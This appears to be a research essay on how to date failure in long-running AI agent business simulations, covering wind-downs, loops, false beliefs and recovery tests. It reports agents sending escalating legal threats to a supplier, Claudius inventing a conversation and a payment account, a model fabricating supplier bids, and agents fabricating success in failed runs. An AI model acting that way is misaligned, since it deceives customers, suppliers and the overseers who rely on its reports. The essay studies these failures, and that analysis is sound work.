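The uncertain dates matter when researchers use them to explain failures. Backlund and Petersson compared the day of the last sale with the day the agent's memory filled up and found a correlation of only 0.167 across nine models. They took this as evidence that growing inputs alone do not explain why performance declines. But the correlation rises to 0.81 without Gemini 2.0 Pro, whose figures probably come from a single run because its average and minimum results are identical. The higher correlation doesn't show that full memory causes the failures, since both dates could depend on how quickly an agent moves through the simulated days. Their stronger argument is that Sonnet kept selling for an average of 51 days after its memory filled up. A longer run could only move the last sale later, so the true gap may be larger.

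### Companies with no customers and millions in cash

The hardest cases come from CEO-Bench, where Chen and colleagues tracked the number of customers in the best run of each leading model. Claude Opus 4.8's company had no customers by the middle of the 500 days. GPT-5.6 Sol built up its customer base faster, then let it shrink gradually to zero by day 420. Both companies still finished well above their starting cash, with $2.4 million and $11.3 million respectively. Claude Fable 5 kept a smaller customer base into the final week and finished with $12.6 million.

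An evaluator can tell that a company has no customers on the day it loses the last one, but can only identify its last sale in hindsight. Because every company in CEO-Bench starts with no customers, the event would have to be defined as a return to zero after the company has had some, perhaps with a grace period in case the agent wins new ones.

One reading is that both agents abandoned their companies. A subscription business without subscribers has no income, and each agent had enough cash to rebuild. Chen and colleagues describe Opus 4.8 as becoming more passive once it had a cash cushion. Fable 5's result suggests there was still money to make in the second half of the simulation, as does the result of a simple program that used no language model. The program kept its prices fixed, concentrated on one group of customers and finished with $15.8 million.

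The agents may instead have wound down their companies sensibly. Customers and a good product add nothing to a score based on final cash, so an agent that keeps investing in them until the last day is wasting money under the task's rules. GPT-5.6 Sol finished within about 10% of Fable 5, so its last 80 days are hard to call a failure by that measure.

A short calculation shows how much of a wind-down the end date can justify. If a customer brings in m dollars a month after costs, and a share r of customers renew each month, a new customer is worth on average

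m(1 + r + r² + … + rⁿ⁻¹) = m(1 − rⁿ)/(1 − r)

when n payments remain. Suppose m is $25, r is 80%, and it costs $80 in advertising to win a customer. In a business with no end, each customer is worth $125, so advertising always pays. With a fixed end, it pays only while at least five payments remain, since five are worth $84 and four are worth $74. A sensible agent would therefore stop advertising about five months before the end. But it would keep serving the customers it had, and about a third of them would still be there five months later.

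The end date can therefore explain why a customer base shrinks, but it doesn't by itself explain losing every customer. Reaching zero early makes sense only if the remaining customers no longer cover shared costs, such as computing capacity and the development needed to keep up with competitors. That can happen in CEO-Bench, where competitors keep raising what customers expect. But an agent can prepare for the end without losing everyone. On day 469, Fable 5 forecast that weekly spending on operations would fall from $35,000 to $7,000 by the final week and that most customers would renew.

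Opus 4.8's customers may also have left before the agent decided to let them go. A program it wrote on day 231 counted about 16,000 customers whose subscriptions had come up for renewal, of whom about 13,700 had cancelled. Customers may have cancelled because the agent decided to spend less on the product, or the agent may have decided to spend less because customers were cancelling. To tell which came first, a researcher would have to check whether the agent's memos contained a plan to wind down before the cancellations began.

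On balance, GPT-5.6 Sol's run looks like a wind-down. Opus 4.8's looks more like abandonment, because it gave up income for about half the simulation and finished with a fifth of Fable 5's cash. But these are single runs, which Chen and colleagues selected because each was its model's best.

### What a known end date changes

Both readings are possible only because the agent knew when the simulation would end. A fixed, announced end date turns a continuing task into an episodic one. A result such as "the agent ran a company for 500 days" is therefore little evidence about day 501, because the agent may have spent the final months making sure nothing of value was left by then.

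An agent may plan badly even when it knows the end date. Chen and colleagues also ran a 50-day version of CEO-Bench and told the agents about the shorter period. No model finished with more cash than it started with. In the full simulation, Fable 5's best run had spent its cash down to about $626,000 by day 30, an investment that paid off over the following 470 days. In the 50-day version, the same spending would have been a mistake because only 20 days would have been left to recover the money.

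The task's wording can also make neglect look like good planning, or good planning look like neglect. The brief in E-Commerce Bench states the number of days and defines the score as the final total of the agent's bank account and wallet. In 11 of the 90 runs, customers' orders were cancelled during the last two weeks because the agent had not shipped them. Fan and colleagues describe agents dropping this work as the year ends, although they caution that the final settlement cancels some orders automatically. Shipping would usually have been profitable, since the settlement pays out all money still in escrow. But the brief describes a delay before that money reaches the wallet and leaves escrow out of the stated score, so an agent that followed the brief literally had a reason to stop shipping about nine days before the end.

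How a benchmark is scored also affects whether an agent has reason to keep restocking. The original Vending-Bench counted unsold stock, so buying goods shortly before the end didn't lower an agent's score. Vending-Bench 2 counts only money, as Epoch AI explains, so an agent that knows the end date has a good reason to let the machine run empty.

One remedy is to choose the end date at random and hide it from the agent. If the simulation has the same small chance q of ending each day, the agent always expects the same amount of time to remain, however long it has been running. With q at 1/500, the average run lasts 500 days. A profit k days away then counts for (1 − q)ᵏ of its value, because that is the chance that the business will still be running. Reinforcement learning uses the same discounting for continuing tasks, with γ equal to 1 − q. The agent would have no more reason to wind down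 on day 420 than on day 20. However, some runs would be very short and others very long and expensive.

Another remedy is to include the value of the customers and stock in the final score, as a buyer would when pricing the company. This requires estimating their worth, and agents could learn to exploit a bad estimate.

### When stopping is the right decision

Waiting is often part of the job. As in the Sonnet run, many breakdowns in Vending-Bench began when an agent tried to stock goods that had not yet arrived, and waiting a few hours would usually have solved the problem. A test for inaction must therefore allow for the longest normal delay in the business. In E-Commerce Bench, orders placed during a five-day shutdown of a logistics hub take five times as long to arrive, so a shop could run out of stock for a while through no fault of the agent.

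Closing part of a business can also be good management. GPT-5.6 Sol, the top earner in E-Commerce Bench, opened nine stores per run on average. Because it could have only four open at once, it must have closed at least five in a typical run.

In economics, an activity is usually worth continuing if it earns enough to cover the costs that would disappear if it stopped. A store that brings in ¥90 a day before running costs and costs ¥130 a day to keep open should close unless it is likely to improve. This decision should take into account what the remaining stock would sell for, not what the agent paid for it. Closing a whole business also requires the owner's permission, and a responsible agent would first ship outstanding orders, pay the bills and sell what it could. The Sonnet agent's closure does not meet this standard, because the agent had enough money to continue and no evidence that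 the machine would lose money once stocked.

With some businesses, an agent fails by continuing to run them. On 1 April, the Qwen3.5-Plus agent that later went bankrupt in E-Commerce Bench still had about ¥19,200 in total assets, but its four stores were losing money and its warehouse held more than 1,600 unsold items. Closing the stores and selling off the stock that day would have preserved almost all of that money. The agent kept all four stores open, and a month later it had ¥15 in the bank.

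## When is a loop beyond recovery?

An agent can stay solvent and use its tools every day while stuck in a loop, meaning that it acts without making progress. Agents sometimes get out of loops, so a loop is a failure event only if the agent would never leave it. Researchers can't confirm that from a run that ends, so they have to settle for a time limit or an estimated probability of recovery.

### Exact repetition, variation and escalation

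The simplest loop is exact repetition, which *DeLoop* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) defines as a tool call that repeats an earlier call in the run with the same arguments and returns the same observation. An agent that checks its inbox twice and finds a new email the second time has not looped.

This definition suits a short task better than running a shop. An agent that counts 40 cans in storage on two quiet mornings has made the same call and got the same answer, so almost any healthy shop would have a "loop" within weeks. Other detectors look only at recent steps. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes one that looks for a repeated call within a sliding window, and another that reacts when the agent's state has not changed for a set number of steps. OpenHands, a platform for coding agents, uses a stricter test described by Chen, Singh and colleagues. It requires four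 identical actions in a row, each with the same result.

Searching for identical calls misses repetition with variation, in which the agent changes the arguments each time but achieves no more than before. It also misses escalation, in which each attempt is more extreme than the last. To detect either pattern, a researcher needs a measure of progress that doesn't depend on the agent's messages, such as sales or goods moved into the machine.

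Even exact repetition is often temporary. Chen, Singh and colleagues found that across six models, 59.5% of runs with at least one repeat failed, compared with 33.4% of runs without one. About two in five looping runs succeeded. Loops became more common when the agent had to shorten its history. Qwen3-8B, a small model, looped in 29.0% of runs with its full history and 57.3% when it summarised older steps. When the researchers deleted the record of the last completed call from 300 histories, the agent immediately repeated that call in 48.8% of samples, up from 3.3%. An agent that runs a business for a year cannot keep its full history in context, so it is probably more prone to loops than one with a short task.

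Blocking repeated calls doesn't stop an agent from attempting them. When software refused repeated calls and returned the earlier result instead, Qwen3-8B still tried to repeat itself in 71.3% of tasks, about as often as without the blocker (69.8%). A loop detector should therefore count blocked calls as well as those that go through.

### Three long loops in Vending-Bench

Backlund and Petersson describe three runs whose long loops were very different. In one, the o3-mini agent believed that goods still in transit had arrived, and looked for someone who could fix the problem. Later, it typed out its tool calls as ordinary sentences over a stretch of about 1,300 messages, roughly half of which were the test software's reminders to continue. The run ended at its cap of 2,000 messages, so the loop must have begun around message 700. A detector that compares tool calls would have missed this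 loop because the agent wasn't making any.

The Claude 3.5 Haiku agent checked its storage once, before its order had arrived, and concluded that the supplier had taken the money and sent nothing. It then emailed the supplier every day, gradually shortening its notice of legal action from 30 days to one second. By then it was demanding $30,926.50, made up of a $272.50 refund, $154 for 77 days of fees and at least $30,500 for the destruction of its business. At message 1,781 it put its damages at $54,520.50. Backlund and Petersson number the one-second notice both 1,460 and 1,081, but the lower number fits better because they list the notice before message 1,319. Unlike the o3-mini agent, this one kept using its tools, so simulated days passed and the daily fee used up its money.

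The Gemini 2.0 Flash agent declared failure at message 245 and stopped giving useful replies, but it later recovered. At message 970 it begged for something to do and offered to search the web for cat videos. By message 1,002 it was narrating its own actions as a third-person story about a listless agent checking its inbox. At message 1,081 it noticed the date on an email it had seen before and worked out that the products had arrived after its attempt to stock them. It asked the subordinate agent to try again, and the machine made some sales.

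If a study counts a loop as a failure after 500 messages without progress, the result depends on whether progress means a valid tool call or a sale.

| Run | Loop begins | Last known state | 500 messages without a tool call | 500 messages without a sale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | Around message 700 | Still stuck at message 2,000 | Failure (correct) | Failure (correct) |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Unclear, but weeks of simulated time before the one-second notice | Still making threats at message 1,781 | No failure (wrong) | Failure (very probably correct) |
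| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Message 245 | Selling again after message 1,081 | Probably failure (wrong) | Failure (wrong) |

"Correct" here means only that the agent had not recovered by the end of the record. Both rules misclassify the Gemini run. The tool-call rule also misses the Haiku run, because sending an angry email is a valid tool call.

The timeout would have to be longer than 836 messages to avoid counting the Gemini run as a failure. But then a loop that began after message 1,164 could never count as a failure, because the run would reach its cap first. The Claude 3.5 Sonnet run that ended 685 messages after the agent's refusal would not count as a failure either.

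### Why nobody can observe "never"

Computer scientists faced the same problem in proving programs correct. Lamport (1977), in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, distinguished safety properties, which state that something will not happen, from liveness properties, which state that something must happen. "The shop never misses its fee for ten days in a row" is a safety property, while "Whenever the agent gets stuck, it eventually returns to useful work" is a liveness property.

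Alpern and Schneider made the distinction precise in *Defining Liveness* (1985). They treat an execution as an infinite sequence of states and a property P as a set of such sequences.

- P is a safety property if every execution that violates it has a finite opening part after which no continuation can satisfy P.
- P is a liveness property if every finite sequence of states has some continuation that satisfies P.

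A violation of a safety property therefore happens at an identifiable point. A liveness property can still be satisfied after any finite history, because the required event could happen next. For example, the o3-mini agent could have made a valid tool call at message 2,001.

Adding a deadline removes the difficulty. In *Session 9 Liveness* of his online course, Lamport points out that "this happens within a billion years" is a safety property, since an observer needs to watch for only a billion years. Any rule for declaring a loop permanent also adds a deadline, replacing "eventually" with "within k messages". *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) lists the limits that developers place on agents in practice, including maximum turns, timeouts, retry limits and budgets, all of which are deadlines in this sense.

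Lamport allows one exception, since someone who knows how a program works may be able to infer that it will never finish. MIT CSAIL's *Detecting and Escaping Infinite Loops with Jolt* describes a tool that checks whether an ordinary program is in exactly the same state after two successive passes through a loop. If it is, the next pass will be the same too. Jolt detected seven of eight infinite loops this way, and missed the eighth because that loop changed the program's state on every pass. An agent's state nearly always changes too, because each message adds to the history. Even an identical state can lead to a different reply, because a language model's output is usually partly random.

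This randomness also means that a loop shouldn't have to last forever to count as beyond recovery. If each reply has the same chance p of ending a loop, the chance of still being stuck after n replies is (1 − p)ⁿ, which approaches zero as n grows for any p above zero. The o3-mini agent stayed stuck for about 650 replies, which is compatible with any p up to 0.46% at 95% confidence. If p were 0.1%, the agent would take 1,000 replies on average to break out, so a longer run might well have recorded a recovery.

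It is more useful to define irrecoverability as a low probability of recovery within a stated allowance. For a run with history h and an allowance of b further messages or days, let

R(h, b) = P(the agent resumes useful work within b | h).

The loop counts as beyond recovery if R(h, b) is below a chosen threshold ε, such as 15%. For a business, the runway is a sensible upper limit for b, because a recovery after the money runs out is of little use to the owner.

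### The meltdown onset point

Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) tried to detect a breakdown from the pattern of tool use alone. In *Beyond pass@1*, they ran ten open-weight models through 23,392 attempts at tasks in software, web research and document processing. They call it a "meltdown" when an agent goes from coherent work, even if mistaken, to incoherent behaviour such as looping or inventing tool output. Their "meltdown onset point" is meant to mark when this change happens.

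The calculation uses the last five tool calls. It ignores their arguments and results, and takes only the share pᵢ of calls that went to each tool i. The entropy of the window measures how evenly the agent spread its calls across tools:

H(t) = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ.

The onset is the first step at which the entropy H(t) is above 1.711 bits and higher than it was five steps earlier. With only five calls, entropy can take few values.

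| Last five calls | Entropy in bits | Above 1.711? |
|---|---|---|
| One tool five times | 0 | No |
| Two tools, used three times and twice | 0.97 | No |
| Three tools, used twice, twice and once | 1.52 | No |
| Four tools, one of them used twice | 1.92 | Yes |
| Five different tools | 2.32 | Yes |

The detector therefore reacts when an agent uses at least four different tools in five calls after a less varied stretch. An agent that repeats the same call forever scores zero, the lowest possible value. Khanal and colleagues attribute some meltdowns to a model calling one tool repeatedly with small changes, but their formula would give this a low score. Their separate rule for exact loops ended a run when the same call with the same arguments appeared three times within six steps.

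On the longest tasks, the detector flagged meltdowns in 19% of runs by DeepSeek V3 and 13% by MiniMax M2.5, but at most 4% for any other model. These two models were also among the three most successful. Khanal and colleagues call this a paradox and suggest that strong models try ambitious strategies that sometimes spiral out of control. A simpler explanation is that strong models use a wider mix of tools, which the detector wrongly counts as confusion. The detector flagged no meltdowns by Llama 3.1 8B on the longest tasks, though the model completed only 8% of them.

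The study does not show which of these explanations is right, because its table of the detector's precision and recall is blank. Khanal and colleagues describe a plan to tune the thresholds against hand-labelled runs. But the two thresholds they used came from 1,590 attempts at short tasks, and neither is among the values in the plan.

In a shop, the detector would probably raise an alarm over ordinary restocking. Suppose an agent skips to the next morning seven times in a row because the machine is full. It then reads its email, checks its storage and sends the subordinate agent to refill the machine. After the third of these calls, the last five calls include four different tools, and entropy has risen from 0 to 1.92, which would count as a meltdown. An agent that only alternated between threatening a supplier and skipping to the next day would never score above 0.97.

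### Copying the run and counting recoveries

A more direct test is to copy the run at the suspected point and see what happens next. It takes four steps.

1. Save the agent's history and notes, along with the full state of the simulated business, including its cash, stock, emails and orders in transit.
2. Define recovery in advance, for example as a week of normal trading, so that a single lucky sale doesn't count.
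3. Start n copies with different random seeds and give each the same allowance of messages or days.
4. Count the copies that recover and calculate an upper bound on the chance of recovery.

If each copy has a chance r of recovering, all n copies stay stuck with probability (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for r gives the 95% upper bound on r, 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

| Copies, none of which recover | Upper 95% bound on the chance of recovery |
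|---|---|
| 4 | 53% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

Even if none of the 20 copies recovers, up to about 14% of loops could still end by themselves. If one copy recovers, that upper bound rises to 22%.

Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of test on coding agents in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*. They took 47 failed runs by one agent, restarted it from many points in each, and measured how often it then succeeded. They defined the point of no return as the earliest step from which the upper 95% bound on the chance of success stays at or below 15%. They found such a point in every run, using an average of 331 continuations per run.

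Four language models also read the same runs and marked the first mistake in each. At 66% of the marked steps, the agent's chance of success had not fallen. This is a good reason not to decide when a loop became irrecoverable by picking the message in the transcript where things seem to go wrong.

Using too few copies weakens the test. *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* (2026), a study of models that control simulated robots, ran four copies from each point. If all four fail, the chance of success could still be as high as 53%, although the study's rule also requires success to stay rare at every later point tested. The study excluded points of no return late in a run, because copies started there can fail by running out of steps. In the coding study, 31% of copies ran out of steps. A business with no endpoint has no natural step limit, so researchers can avoid this problem by giving every copy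 the same number of new steps, wherever it starts.

Running the test with twenty copies that each continue for 1,000 messages would use about 250 million tokens. That is about as much as ten full Vending-Bench runs, most of which use around 25 million tokens and take five to ten hours each. The simulator must also save its state throughout the run. Shen and colleagues rebuilt past states by running the recorded commands again, which worked for 74% of the runs they tried. This method would work less well in Vending-Bench because a language model writes the suppliers' replies. The test is impossible with a real shop because nobody can copy its customers and suppliers.

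### Recovery unaided, after a prompt and after a restart

A loop may be permanent if the agent is left alone but easy to end with a little help, so a study has to specify what help the copies receive. To test unaided recovery, the study gives the copies exactly what the original agent got. In Vending-Bench this includes the reminder to keep using tools, which the o3-mini agent received about 650 times. The agent was writing its tool calls in the wrong form, but the reminder didn't include this information. A single message explaining the error might have ended the loop, and the copying test could be used to find out.

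A standard prompt is a fixed message that software sends whenever it detects a loop. In *TraceGraph*, Nian, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested one on coding agents. Their detector looked for states similar to those in which earlier runs had failed, and copied the run when it found one. Copies that continued unchanged solved 40.4% of the tasks. Those that received a note about the recent evidence solved 42.9%, and those whose replies the researchers made more random solved 43.5%. The gain from the note was small enough to be chance. More relevant here, agents solved 40% of the tasks without help after the detector had identified their state as a trap. Annotators judged 36% of a sample of trap regions to be exploration.

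Agents stuck in a loop often have other actions available. *CANDID* (2026) sampled four next actions whenever a computer-use agent, which operates ordinary software through its screen, was repeating itself. All four differed from one another in 47.7% of cases and were the same in only 8.4%. A different action may not help, but this suggests that many loops would end if the agent sampled another action.

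A restart clears the agent's history. Shen and colleagues restarted their coding agent in 30 cases where their measurements favoured restarting, and it succeeded 39% of the time, compared with 26% for continuing. These restarts also returned the files to their original condition. *AgentRewind* (2026) similarly restores both an agent's history and its workspace to an earlier checkpoint. An owner who erases a shop agent's memory still cannot take back its payments or emails, so success rates from coding tasks may overstate how well restarts would work in a business.

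The Haiku agent would have been a good candidate for a restart because its goods had arrived, and a new agent that checked the storage would have found them. But the restart would have to clear the agent's saved notes as well as its history. Even then, the new agent might read weeks of threats in the old emails and resume the dispute.

A study should therefore report a separate recovery rate for each kind of help. Suppose that none of 20 copies recovers unaided, five recover after a standard prompt, and 18 recover after a restart. The prompt and the restart are automatic, and the researchers fix them in advance, unlike a rescue in which a human operator reads the logs and decides what to do. An owner whose software restarts the agent every night would usually lose a day's sales to this loop, but if the software never intervenes, the agent will very probably stay stuck for good.

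## Is a false belief about the business already a failure?

Many breakdowns in Vending-Bench began with a mistake about stock, while the agent still had plenty of money. If a false belief that the records contradict causes everything that goes wrong later, the failure arguably began when the agent formed that belief. But agents often form such beliefs and correct many of them, so counting each one as a failure would make almost every run a failure.

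### From a late delivery to a breakdown

Backlund and Petersson trace most of these mistakes to the order confirmation email, which gives an expected arrival date. On the morning of that date, the agent assumes the goods are in storage and tries to stock the machine, although the delivery may not come until later in the day. When this fails, the agent tries to solve a problem that doesn't exist.

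The belief that the goods have arrived is usually false for only a few hours, and it becomes true without the agent doing anything. The agent then concludes that the system is broken or that the goods will never come, and this second belief does far more damage. Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash both kept believing it long after their goods had arrived. Under a rule that dates failure to the first false belief, the failure would be the mistake about the delivery time, which the agent would have corrected by checking the storage again that afternoon.

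Gemini 1.5 Pro thought it was down to its last few dollars when it still had about half its money, and it had also misunderstood a delivery. It could have paid the daily fee for another four months, but an agent that wrongly believes it is broke cannot judge whether to buy stock. That is a good reason to say it had already failed.

Studies of coding agents also suggest that failure begins early. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,184 failed runs in which agents worked through a computer's command line. Annotators placed the decisive error at a median of about step 7, the point after which the agent never recovered at about step 12, and the first visible sign of trouble at about step 16. The median run was 27 steps long. The most common cause of decisive errors, at 30.7%, was a false premise, meaning that the agent acted on an assumption it had not checked. For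 example, one agent learned that a program for running commands as an administrator was missing, wrongly concluded that it lacked permission to create a folder, and built the folder somewhere else.

Shen and colleagues restarted failed coding runs from many points and found that the decisive step came 28% of the way through the median run. In 35 of 47 runs, it came no later than the agent's first edit to the code. The agent had usually gone wrong while still investigating the problem, so dating failure from the first visibly wrong action would place many failures too late.

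However, an early error is a poor reason to count a run as failed if the agent goes on to do well. Zhao and colleagues found that 71% of successful runs had recovered from at least one error. Even in the Vending-Bench run that finished with the highest net worth, the Claude 3.5 Sonnet agent kept ordering new products when the machine ran low instead of using those it already had in storage. It may have lost track of them.

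### The Claudius episode

In spring 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month, under the name Claudius. Anthropic's *Project Vend* reports that on 31 March the agent invented a conversation about restocking with Sarah, a nonexistent employee of Andon Labs. When a real employee pointed this out, the agent threatened to find another restocking service. Overnight, it claimed to have signed its contract in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the family's address in *The Simpsons*.

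The next morning the agent promised to deliver products itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Employees objected that a language model cannot wear clothes, and the agent tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security staff. Then it noticed that the date was April Fool's Day. Its notes described a meeting that never happened, in which security staff told it that someone had modified it, as a joke, to believe it was a person. The agent gave employees this explanation and went back to normal work. Anthropic does not know what triggered the episode or how the agent recovered.

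If any false belief counts as failure, Claudius failed on 31 March and arguably never recovered, because it replaced one false belief with another. It did not fail if failure means that the agent stops running the shop. For a time, Claudius also told customers to send payments to an account it had made up, a less dramatic mistake that probably mattered more to the business.

### Which error comes first

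Researchers define the first error in different ways. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied 2,518 runs in software engineering, computer use and science in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*. They count a step as an error if the agent commits to a decision that is wrong on the evidence available at the time and leads away from any path that could still solve the task. The first error is the earliest such step, even if the agent later makes up for it.

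Judging a decision by the evidence available at the time is particularly important in a shop. Epoch AI notes that Vending-Bench 2 includes delayed and failed deliveries and dishonest suppliers. An agent that trusts a plausible delivery date may just be unlucky if the goods arrive late, but ignoring a cancellation email is an error.

*CORRECT* (2025) looks instead for the decisive error. Let R(τ) be 1 if a run τ succeeded and 0 if it failed, and let τ[k] be the same run with a correct alternative at step k. The decisive error is at

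k* = the earliest k for which R(τ) = 0 and R(τ[k]) = 1.

*TrajAudit* (2026) describes a direct test of such labels. Annotators wrote a correction for the marked step in each of 30 failed coding runs, and the agent succeeded in all 30 when it resumed from the corrected step. *EmbodiedLab* (2026), a benchmark in which agents carry out laboratory experiments, uses a related rule that excludes any error the agent corrects.

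These rules for decisive errors require researchers to know how the run ended. A shop has no final success or failure, and nobody can tell on the day of an error whether the agent will correct it next week, so the decisive error, like the last sale, is not a stopping time. Rahman and colleagues' definition is easier to adapt, by replacing "any path that could still solve the task" with "any reasonable way of running the shop". But in about 43% of the failed runs in their study, the failure built up gradually, with no single turning point.

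### Ignorance, bad forecasts and lies

Suppose a shop has 40 cans in storage. An agent that believes there are 100 has a false belief. An agent that doesn't know the number, and counts the cans before ordering more, is only ignorant. If the agent knows there are 40 and expects to sell them all by Friday, but sells ten, it has made a bad forecast. If it knows there are 40 but tells a supplier it has none, hoping for a faster delivery, it has made a false statement while holding a true belief.

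A study that only compared the agent's messages with the ledger would record a lie to a supplier as a false belief. This problem arises in practice with strong models. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Claude Opus 5 fabricated supplier bids in the competitive version of Vending-Bench. If it did this to get lower prices, the fake bids are evidence of dishonesty, not of confusion about the business.

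False statements can also result from failure. Zhao and colleagues found that agents fabricated success in 26% of failed runs, and that 84% of the fabrication began at or after the point from which the agent never recovered. Researchers can check whether an agent's private notes agree with its public statements, but this is not conclusive, since Claudius recorded its imaginary meeting in its own notes.

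### Measuring what an agent believes

The simplest method is for software to compare the cash and stock figures in an agent's notes with the business records every day. But the agent may not act on its notes. Backlund and Petersson report that Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote a long summary of each day's business but never read one back, so a wrong figure in an old summary would probably have had little effect.

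Researchers can also ask the agent for a forecast. In CEO-Bench, Chen and colleagues had agents predict each week how much cash their company would have four weeks later. They compared each model's average error over the first four weeks with how long its company survived. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made much smaller errors than Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.20, which went bankrupt in every run. Early forecasts separated the strong models from the weak ones, but five models are too few to establish a general rule.

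A cash forecast depends on both the agent's belief about its current cash and its understanding of the market, so a study should ask the agent for today's balance as well as next month's. If it gets today's right and next month's wrong, it has made a bad forecast but has no false belief about its current cash. Accurate forecasts don't prove competence either. An idle agent in Vending-Bench could predict its cash perfectly, because it loses exactly $56 every four weeks. The same dollar error is also a larger percentage of a smaller balance. An error of $20,000 is 2% of $1 million but 200% of $10,000, so percentage error would tend to rise before a bankruptcy even if the agent's understanding of the business had not worsened.

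A third method infers beliefs from actions. Chen and colleagues measured how much of its advertising money each agent spent on the best channel for a given group of customers. The simulator does not reveal which channel that is, and random guessing would put 20% there. The two strong models spent more than that, and the three weak ones spent less. A share well below 20% would suggest that an agent had settled on a wrong answer, since an agent that knew nothing should do about as well as chance. But a small shortfall could be luck, or the agent might have had another reason for its choice.

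These methods can disagree even when the researchers know the truth exactly. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) had three open-weight language models play games with hidden information, including a form of poker. They trained simple statistical models, called probes, to predict hidden facts, such as an opponent's card, from a language model's internal activity, and also asked the language model directly. The probes were more accurate than the language models' own answers in four of five comparisons. The language models' actions were also a poor guide to their beliefs, since choosing the best action for the belief inferred from the probe would have improved the result in about 95% of games.

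An agent's internal activity may therefore contain accurate information that appears in neither its answers nor its actions. Sobotka and colleagues could not probe closed models such as GPT-5, whose makers do not give outsiders access to that activity. The information an agent acts on matters more to an owner. A study of a shop can reasonably define the agent's beliefs by the notes and statements that agree with its actions, if it describes the method.

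### When a false belief is material

Accountants call an error material if it could affect someone's decisions. A similar test can keep trivial mistakes out of a count of failures. A false belief about a business is material if it meets all of these conditions:

- It concerns cash, stock or obligations, such as unpaid bills and promised deliveries.
- It persists after contrary evidence, which the agent has either received or could get from a routine check.
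- It drives an action, or a decision not to act.

The second condition has the best support. Zhao and colleagues found signs of an error about equally often in successful and failed runs (74% and 72%). But agents responded to at least one such sign before recovery became impossible in 92% of the successful runs and only 37% of the failed ones.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* found a similar pattern in 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In 68 of them, evidence against the error appeared before the failure, but agents acted on it in only seven. In 19 others, an agent acknowledged the evidence and carried on as before. A language model labelled the runs and no human checked a sample, so these counts are rough. The paper also describes an office agent that sent a question to the wrong colleague, believed it had asked the right one, and spent 81 turns waiting for a reply.

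The condition has to include evidence that routine checks would have revealed, because Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, never saw its goods in storage. Otherwise, an agent could avoid being counted as having a material false belief by never checking anything.

| Belief | Cash, stock or obligations? | Persists after contrary evidence? | Drives an action? | Material? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An order due today has arrived by morning | Yes | No, if the agent checks again that day | Yes | No |
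| Claude 3.5 Haiku: the goods never came | Yes | Yes, a look in storage would have shown them | Yes, weeks of legal threats | Yes |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro: the money is almost gone | Yes | Probably, since it could check its balance | Unclear | Probably |
| Claudius: it is a person | Only through its promise to deliver in person | Yes, until the next day | Yes, emails to security | Borderline |
| Claudius: customers should pay into an invented account | Yes | Unclear | Yes, it gave customers the details | Probably |

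Under this test, the agent fails on the first date when all three conditions hold. Later events cannot change that date, but the agent may still recover.

### A model of error and recovery

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* uses a small mathematical model to show how much recovery matters. A run is in one of three states: clean, contaminated by an error, or failed. At each step, a clean run becomes contaminated with probability q. A contaminated run becomes clean again with probability r, fails permanently with probability b, and otherwise stays contaminated.

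The paper sets q at 0.03 and b at 0.05 for illustration. An event with probability q at each step takes 1/q steps to occur on average, so the first error comes after about 33 steps. Without recovery, a contaminated run lasts another 1/b = 20 steps on average, so the mean time to failure is about 53 steps.

With recovery, each error lasts 1/(r + b) steps on average and ends in failure with probability b/(r + b). The average run therefore has (r + b)/b errors, including the one that ends it. Multiplying this by the average length of a clean period plus a contaminated one gives the mean time to failure:

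M = (r + b)/b × [1/q + 1/(r + b)] = (q + r + b)/(qb).

If r is 0.25, M is 0.33/0.0015 = 220 steps. The average run has six errors and recovers from five of them.

| Recovery rate r | Errors that the agent corrects | Mean steps to first error | Mean steps to failure | Runs with an error by step 100 | Runs still going after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 33 | 53 | 95% | 11% |
| 0.022 | 31% | 33 | 68 | 95% | 21% |
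| 0.25 | 83% | 33 | 220 | 95% | 64% |

The time to the first error is the same in every row. A study that used it as the endpoint would report a 95% failure rate at step 100 for all three agents, although one of them lasts four times as long as another. It would measure how often agents make errors but not how well they correct them.

The middle row is based roughly on data from Rahman and colleagues, who found that agents still solved the task in 30.5% of the runs in which they made a mistake. Their data also suggest that 0.03 is a plausible error rate for some work. In software engineering, 3.0% of steps were wrong after a correct step, compared with 40.4% after a wrong one.

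The model is too simple because it gives a contaminated run the same chance of recovery at every step, so corrected errors and fatal ones should last equally long on average. Zhao and colleagues found that successful recoveries took a median of 5 steps, while failed attempts went on for 12. Agents may become less likely to recover as an error persists, or some errors may be harder to correct from the start. Either way, an error that has lasted a long time is less likely to be corrected than a new one.

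### How often agents recover

*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) provides the most pessimistic evidence, from 10,664 runs by nine models on four artificial tasks. The first error tended to come about a third of the way through a run, and agents rarely recovered from it. In long runs, average accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third to 44% in the last. Mittal describes errors as absorbing states, which corresponds to a recovery rate of zero in the three-state model.

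That may not be true of shops. If it were, the first error would be a reasonable endpoint, since failure would be only a matter of time. But the tasks made recovery difficult. In one, the agent made a series of edits to a short text, so an early slip spoiled every later step. In another, it tracked several account balances through a series of operations. A shopkeeper who loses count can check the shelf or the bank statement. Most of the models were also small or old by late 2026, including Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o mini.

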